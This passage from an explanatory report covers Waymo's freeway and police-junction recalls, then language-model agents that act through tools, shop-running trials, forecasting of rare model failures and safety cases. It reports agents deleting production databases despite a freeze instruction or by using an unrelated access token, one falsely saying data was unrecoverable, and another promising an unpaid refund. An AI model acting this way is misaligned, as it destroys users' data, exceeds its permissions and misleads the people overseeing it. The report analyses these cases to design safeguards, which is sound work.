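| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
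| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

The first 13 cases led to a recall of 3,871 cars, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In some cases the software did not recognise the construction zone. In others it steered the car between the cones because it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars in May, told CBS News that it sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights.

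Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents, eased the restrictions once it had improved how its cars responded to closures, and restricted it again after 18 May. Its June update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that cars avoided planned closures and could get more remote help if they entered one. Freeway rides resumed from 25 June.

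The incursions of October and November followed, including three on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a day after the Burlingame incursions, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway, and briefly used the shoulder. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

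Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars. It said none of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or an injury. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy, so the ban on freeway driving was the only protection. This ban is much easier to enforce than the one on flood-prone streets, because freeways are fixed and marked on the map. However, it inconveniences passengers and may also reduce safety, since they may spend longer on streets with junctions and pedestrians.

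Twelve of the first 13 incidents happened on two days, which the totals don't show. A closure that confuses one car will probably confuse the next one running the same software, so seven cars in one evening may amount to a single failure repeated seven times. If the company blocked a stretch of road for its whole fleet as soon as one car entered a closed lane, later cars would not have to recognise the closure themselves.

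### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for the same 4,488 cars, about junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, apparently drawing on the same filing, reports that the junction looked clear and the car moved off, then collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

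The software seems to have treated the officer's signal as applying only while the officer was visible. Uber's test car made a related error in 2018 when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier path. A rule that every instruction stays in force until the officer gives another would have prevented the collision, but a car following that rule could wait indefinitely after the officer left.

Waymo sent out an update from mid-September to 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is too soon to judge the result.

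### Whether a fix carries over

Cruise's car pulled over when it should have stayed still. Waymo's cars moved off to avoid holding up a bus, slowed for a flood but kept going, and drove between cones to avoid something else. In each case, a reason to move outweighed a better reason to stop or stay out. Waymo corrected this for school buses in November 2025, but its cars made the same kind of mistake on the freeway six months later, which suggests that the correction applied to little besides school buses.

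A more general rule might be to stop whenever the situation is unclear. But the power cut showed that hundreds of cars stopping to request guidance can block streets that fire engines need, and a car that stops on a freeway is itself in danger. Engineers therefore have to decide how much caution each situation calls for, since the right response to a school bus may be wrong at a dark traffic light.

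A fix can also fail in the situation it was written for, because different faults can produce the same mistake. The August release and the remote worker's wrong answer both led to a car passing a school bus. The June update addressed both causes Waymo had found for the construction-zone incidents, but cars still drove into closed lanes in the autumn.

This evidence is one-sided, however, because recall filings describe situations in which cars failed. If the June update also enabled cars to avoid hundreds of closures unlike those in Phoenix and the Bay Area, nobody outside Waymo would know.

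### How many miles would be enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the rule of three to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate was no higher, its cars would need to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Measuring the rate is much harder than putting a limit on it. The uncertainty in a count of k random events is about 1.96/√k of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

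Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles by June 2026, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. In autumn 2025, NHTSA put the fleet's pace at two million miles a week. The fleet has grown since then, but even at that pace the total would have reached about 220 million by December 2026, and the true figure is probably higher.

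Waymo could therefore soon pass 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. By September 2025 at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars, although the Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the distance needed rises to about 580 million miles. An analyst could exclude crashes that were someone else's fault, but would then have to exclude them from the figure for human drivers too.

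Software updates also weaken the evidence from earlier miles, as the August 2025 release showed. Those miles still provide some evidence, because most updates presumably make the cars safer.

### Injury rates compared with human drivers

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles of driving to make a useful comparison of their rates. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They took the company's crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA. For human drivers they used police records from the same areas, adjusted to match where Waymo's cars drove and to account for injury crashes not reported to police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes.

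The company later claimed larger reductions in such crashes, 13-fold (about 92%) in June 2026 and 95% by September. An earlier study by the insurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, used liability claims, which depend on who was at fault. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars.

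Waymo's staff wrote or helped to write the main studies, and outsiders cannot fully repeat them without the company's detailed mileage data. The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, so beating it does not show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person in a new car. But the average is the right comparison for deciding whether more robotaxis would make the streets safer, since drunk drivers use those streets too. Even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's benchmark, a 13-fold reduction would still be an 85% reduction.

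The published comparison covers ordinary streets, because Waymo did not open its freeway service to the public until later. It therefore contains no evidence about the driving that California banned.

Philip Koopman objects that a low injury rate can coexist with unacceptable driving. For example, the closed-lane incidents put workers at risk but do not appear in injury statistics because nobody was hurt. Eleven such incidents without an injury are weak evidence of safety. If they were independent, they would rule out only an injury risk above about 24% per incident, and they are even weaker evidence if they share a cause.

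Waymo's defenders can reply that the gains are much larger than these risks. In the company's benchmark, human drivers have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have about 21 such crashes a year. At one-thirteenth of that rate, it would have fewer than two. Even a bad construction-zone accident every year would not cancel that difference.

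But a company can keep that benefit and still remove the hazard, as California required when it barred the cars from freeways and let them continue on other streets.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 is harder to classify. A Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. If so, the software reacted better than a person would have. But NHTSA notes that the crash happened during the morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared, and Waymo's comparison does not settle this.

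### What records of encounters would add

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, and school districts and police record some violations. These records don't include how many times cars handled the same situation correctly. Without that number, a count of incidents cannot show whether a fix worked. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 20 school buses in 20,000 encounters before an update, and another 20 in 100,000 encounters afterwards. The failure rate has fallen by 80% even though the count is the same.

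Waymo's cars log their drives, so the company could in principle publish, for each software version, how many times its cars met each rare situation and how many violations they committed. These counts would also show how much evidence a period without violations provides. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to meet about 30,000 stopped school buses without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that it illegally passes fewer than one in 10,000. For closed lanes, it makes more sense to count closures than cars, because many cars passing the same cones are repeating a single test.

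Encounter records could also help test Koopman's idea that unusual situations have a heavy tail. TNW makes nearly the opposite criticism, that construction zones are an everyday feature of American freeways. School buses are common too. The public record therefore looks more like repeated failure in a few familiar situations than failure in a constant stream of new ones. But regulators act on patterns, so a mistake that happens only once is less likely to lead to a recall and become widely known.

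Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much remains unseen. If a fleet has recorded n surprises, and n₁ of them are of a kind that has occurred exactly once, the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly

n₁ / n.

In Koopman's example of two imaginary cars, the car that faced only 100 kinds of surprise would have seen nearly all of them several times, so n₁/n would be close to zero. The car that faced 100,000 kinds would have had roughly 1,000 surprises, about 990 of them of a kind it saw exactly once, so n₁/n would be about 99%. A company with a complete log could calculate where its own fleet falls between the two.

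How many kinds of rare situation Waymo has faced would depend on how the company sorted its log. If all closed lanes count as one kind, Waymo has seen that kind at least 24 times, and the list of rare situations looks short. If a missed ramp sign in Phoenix, a gap between cones near San Francisco and a police car slowing traffic each need a separate repair, they are different kinds, and there are more kinds than the list of recalls suggests. A practical test is to group the situations that a single update corrects, which requires measuring failures per encounter for each situation before and after the update.

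## Language-model agents that act through software tools, 2023–2026

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. By itself it produces only text, but a short program can run some of that text as commands and add the results to the model's input for the next step. Developers call the combination an agent. Agents became popular with programmers in 2023, and by 2025 companies were selling agents that could write software, edit records and order goods.

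An agent's next command can depend on an error message, a web page or a stray file, so nobody can list all its possible inputs in advance. Most agents also choose each word at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, so the same request can lead to different commands. If an agent runs a destructive command in 1 of every 1,000 attempts at a task, a tester who runs the task 50 times has a 95% chance of never seeing it happen.

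An agent can also do all the damage with a single command, such as one that deletes a database in seconds. Knight Capital's router took 45 minutes and 4 million trades to ruin the firm. The delete command looks much the same whether the database holds test data or customers' records, so a size limit like those on share orders doesn't help.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He told the agent to stop making changes and gave it eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then deleted the production database, which held live records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies. SaaStr later explained that the agent could do this because Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. His instruction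 to stop was only text in the agent's input, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it.

The agent also said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production, according to Fortune (2025). Replit also improved its restore function and gave the agent access to the company's documentation. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion but noted that users still could not enforce a freeze. The separation is also incomplete, because Replit warns in its documentation that an app may use another database connection that its owner has added.

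The best-documented case of 2026 happened on 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, described the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It looked for another, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings.

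PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to the whole account. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's head of solutions, Abdelwahab, replied that narrower tokens existed but admitted that the setup steps made it easiest to create a token with more access than the work required. Both can be right, because most of the narrower tokens he listed are limited in where they work, not in which commands they can run.

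Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its programming interface deleted data immediately. In an earlier support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a customer had asked for any copy of a database from before the evening of 13 April, and a Railway employee had explained that the programming interface bypassed the delay. Railway recovered PocketOS's data within days. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that the delay now applied to deletions made through either the website or the programming interface.

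Crane published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated it afterwards in answer to his question, as it would any other answer. The command, the token and the missing delay are much stronger evidence.

Other reports from 2026 describe similar permissions in less detail. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server. In July 2026, AI developers disclosed that models in misconfigured security tests had reached the systems of real organisations.

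Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and the count is weak evidence of risk without the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

### Agents that run a shop

Trials in which agents run a small business show how much results vary between attempts. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, with $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, email orders, set prices and tell a second agent to stock the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person did the same task once, for five hours.

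| Operator | Average final worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average but made money in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini made money in four. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so the restocking failed. It misread the bankruptcy rule, sent emails announcing that the business had closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee continued. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point at which the model's working memory filled up. A more likely explanation is that an early mistake stays in the text the model reads at every later step.

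Newer models earn more. Andon Labs, which created the test, later released a version that simulates a full year, and reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. It also reported that the model promised a customer a refund and never paid it, so higher profit does not rule out unacceptable actions. Simple rules are still hard to beat at ordering stock. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents ran a network of machines in which every restocking visit cost money, and four of the five did worse than a conventional program with fixed inventory rules.

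Anthropic and Andon Labs also had an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, at first using Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, included not ordering much more than the machine and storeroom could hold. The agent lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes below cost to staff who talked it into discounts.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 in a second phase, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, and its staff grew tired of asking for discounts, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the better models.

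Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent granted about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which makes this a common-cause failure like that of Ariane 5's two guidance units.

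Both agents were also ready to agree to a fixed price for onions delivered in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Many competent shopkeepers would not have known about the law either. A person still had to approve purchases because Anthropic never gave the agent a way to pay.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A test of 1,000 requests will probably miss a failure that only one request in 100,000 provokes. But the model had some small probability of failing even on the requests that caused no failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast the highest failure probability in a much larger set of requests.

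Let p be the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate it for one particular answer from the model's own word probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share S(ψ) of requests scoring above ψ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

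log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the score that one request in n should exceed:

ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a.

In this invented example, a line through the two measured points has a = −3.32 and b = −14.28.

| One request in | Score ψ | Probability of failure | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 0.00000001 | Measured |
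| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 0.1 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the number of zeros in the odds of failure, from 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, then to 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The worst of 1,000 test requests would fail only once in 10,000 tries, so a tester would probably never see it fail. But the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to fail about once in 10 tries.

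Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, though most of the probabilities were tiny. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

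Jones and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down, varying the instructions that describe the model's job. The average error on these questions was 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's test answers may not predict what an agent does with real tools. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they did not test the method under distribution shift.

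### Training models to fail more predictably

A straight-line forecast can mislead if the small test lacks a whole kind of input. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They argue that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can do better.

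They therefore trained the model to be more predictable. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large set that stood in for real use, forecast the worst scores in the large set from the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. Because a model could also become more predictable by failing more often, they blocked adjustments that would directly raise a risk score. In a run without this block and with a fixed split, the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

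The main test was a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially built attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts had a 13% chance of containing at least one, compared with 94% for a set of 891. The training being tested cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both reduced the worst leak probability by about the same amount.

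The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for simply training for a better score. On the toxic messages, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, improving the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a deliberate shift by taking the small sets only from the mildest kind of attack. This raised the original squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same split still cut the error by a factor of about 59, but it needed samples of the harsher attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sources of input can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their rarest cases.

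The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and the language tests scored only the first word of a reply. An agent that deletes something after 50 commands would be harder to score, because the risk depends on what it finds before then. A useful test set for PocketOS would have needed to include a mismatched credential and a powerful token in a nearby file.

### Permissions, undo and confirmation

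Narrow permissions would have stopped the PocketOS deletion whatever the model did, because a token that could only manage web addresses could not have deleted a volume. But they are inconvenient. In a forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user called the new separation between the two databases "a little annoying" and asked for the old arrangement back, and others suggested ways around it. Narrow permissions also can't prevent an agent from misusing access that its task requires, so an agent that has to delete old records can still delete the wrong ones.

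Undo works for those cases if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose people take 12 hours on average to notice a mistake, with the same chance of noticing it each hour. The share of mistakes still unnoticed after Railway's 48 hours is e^(−48/12), or about 2%. If people take a week on average, the share is about 75%. A missing database is obvious within hours, but a wrong figure in one customer's record may not be. Nobody can undo a sent email, and a payment may be hard to recover.

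Undo also takes storage and extra engineering, and it can confuse people. The Railway user meirelon saw deleted volumes still listed during the 48 hours, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). The software engineer Jack Vanlightly argues that companies need a plan for correcting an agent's mistakes, and cites another case, from July 2025, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

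Crane mainly demanded a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Each confirmation requires the owner's attention. If an agent runs 500 commands a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, an owner who confirms every command would approve harmless ones for about 200 days before seeing one to refuse, and by then would probably be clicking as quickly as Citigroup's trader did. If only one command in 1,000 is irreversible and the system asks only about those, the owner gets a request every two days. If all the harmful commands are irreversible, the owner should refuse about one request in 100. Making more actions reversible therefore also makes confirmation more reliable.

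### Safety cases built on fault tolerance

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI, drawing on an engineering method for identifying how each part of a machine could fail. The developer describes the whole system, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies assumptions about the setting. The developer then estimates the risk from each part alone, and finally from parts acting together.

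Clymer and colleagues wrote about catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but the same steps apply to a deleted database. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong database in one task in 10,000, its token permits the deletion one time in 20, and the undo function fails one time in 50. If these failures are independent, the company permanently loses data in one task in 10 million, even though none of the three parts is very reliable by itself.

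The failures at PocketOS were connected. The token's broad access, the immediate deletion and the lack of a confirmation step all suited a trusted program whose owner had already decided what to delete. When that assumption failed, there was no narrower access limit, delay or confirmation step to stop the deletion. The backups were deleted with the volume, although Railway had other copies off site. Examining parts in combination is meant to reveal such connections, but someone has to think of the combination, and a full safety case would be a heavy burden for a company of PocketOS's size.

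Clymer and colleagues distinguish arguments that outside controls will contain a system from arguments that the system will behave well on its own. They consider the second kind harder to make, because an evaluation may miss rare inputs and conditions may change afterward. The forecasting methods could help with rare inputs, but they do little for kinds of input that nobody has sampled.

### Whether better models reduce the need

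Better models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, and safeguards slow down useful work. If a model reliably checked which database it was about to delete, much of the case for asking a person first would disappear. The later results in the shop trials partly support this view. Crane answered that PocketOS had already been using one of the best models on sale, with written rules against destructive commands. The Opus 5 deletion three months later, if the report is accurate, shows that a newer model could still make a similar mistake. Neither case shows how often such mistakes happen, so the rate may well have fallen.

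A lower rate weakens the case for some safeguards more than others. If a safeguard always works, it is worth having when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability of a disaster in each task, L the loss and c the safeguard's cost per task. Suppose a disaster costs $100,000 and happens in one task in 10,000. The expected loss is $10 a task, so a confirmation that takes $1 of someone's time is a bargain. If a better model cuts the rate to one in a million, the expected loss falls to 10 cents and the confirmation is no longer worth it. A 48-hour delay on deletions may cost a fraction of a cent per task, and would be worth keeping at either rate. But companies are likely to give better models access to more valuable systems, and if L rises a hundredfold as well, the confirmation is worth its dollar again.
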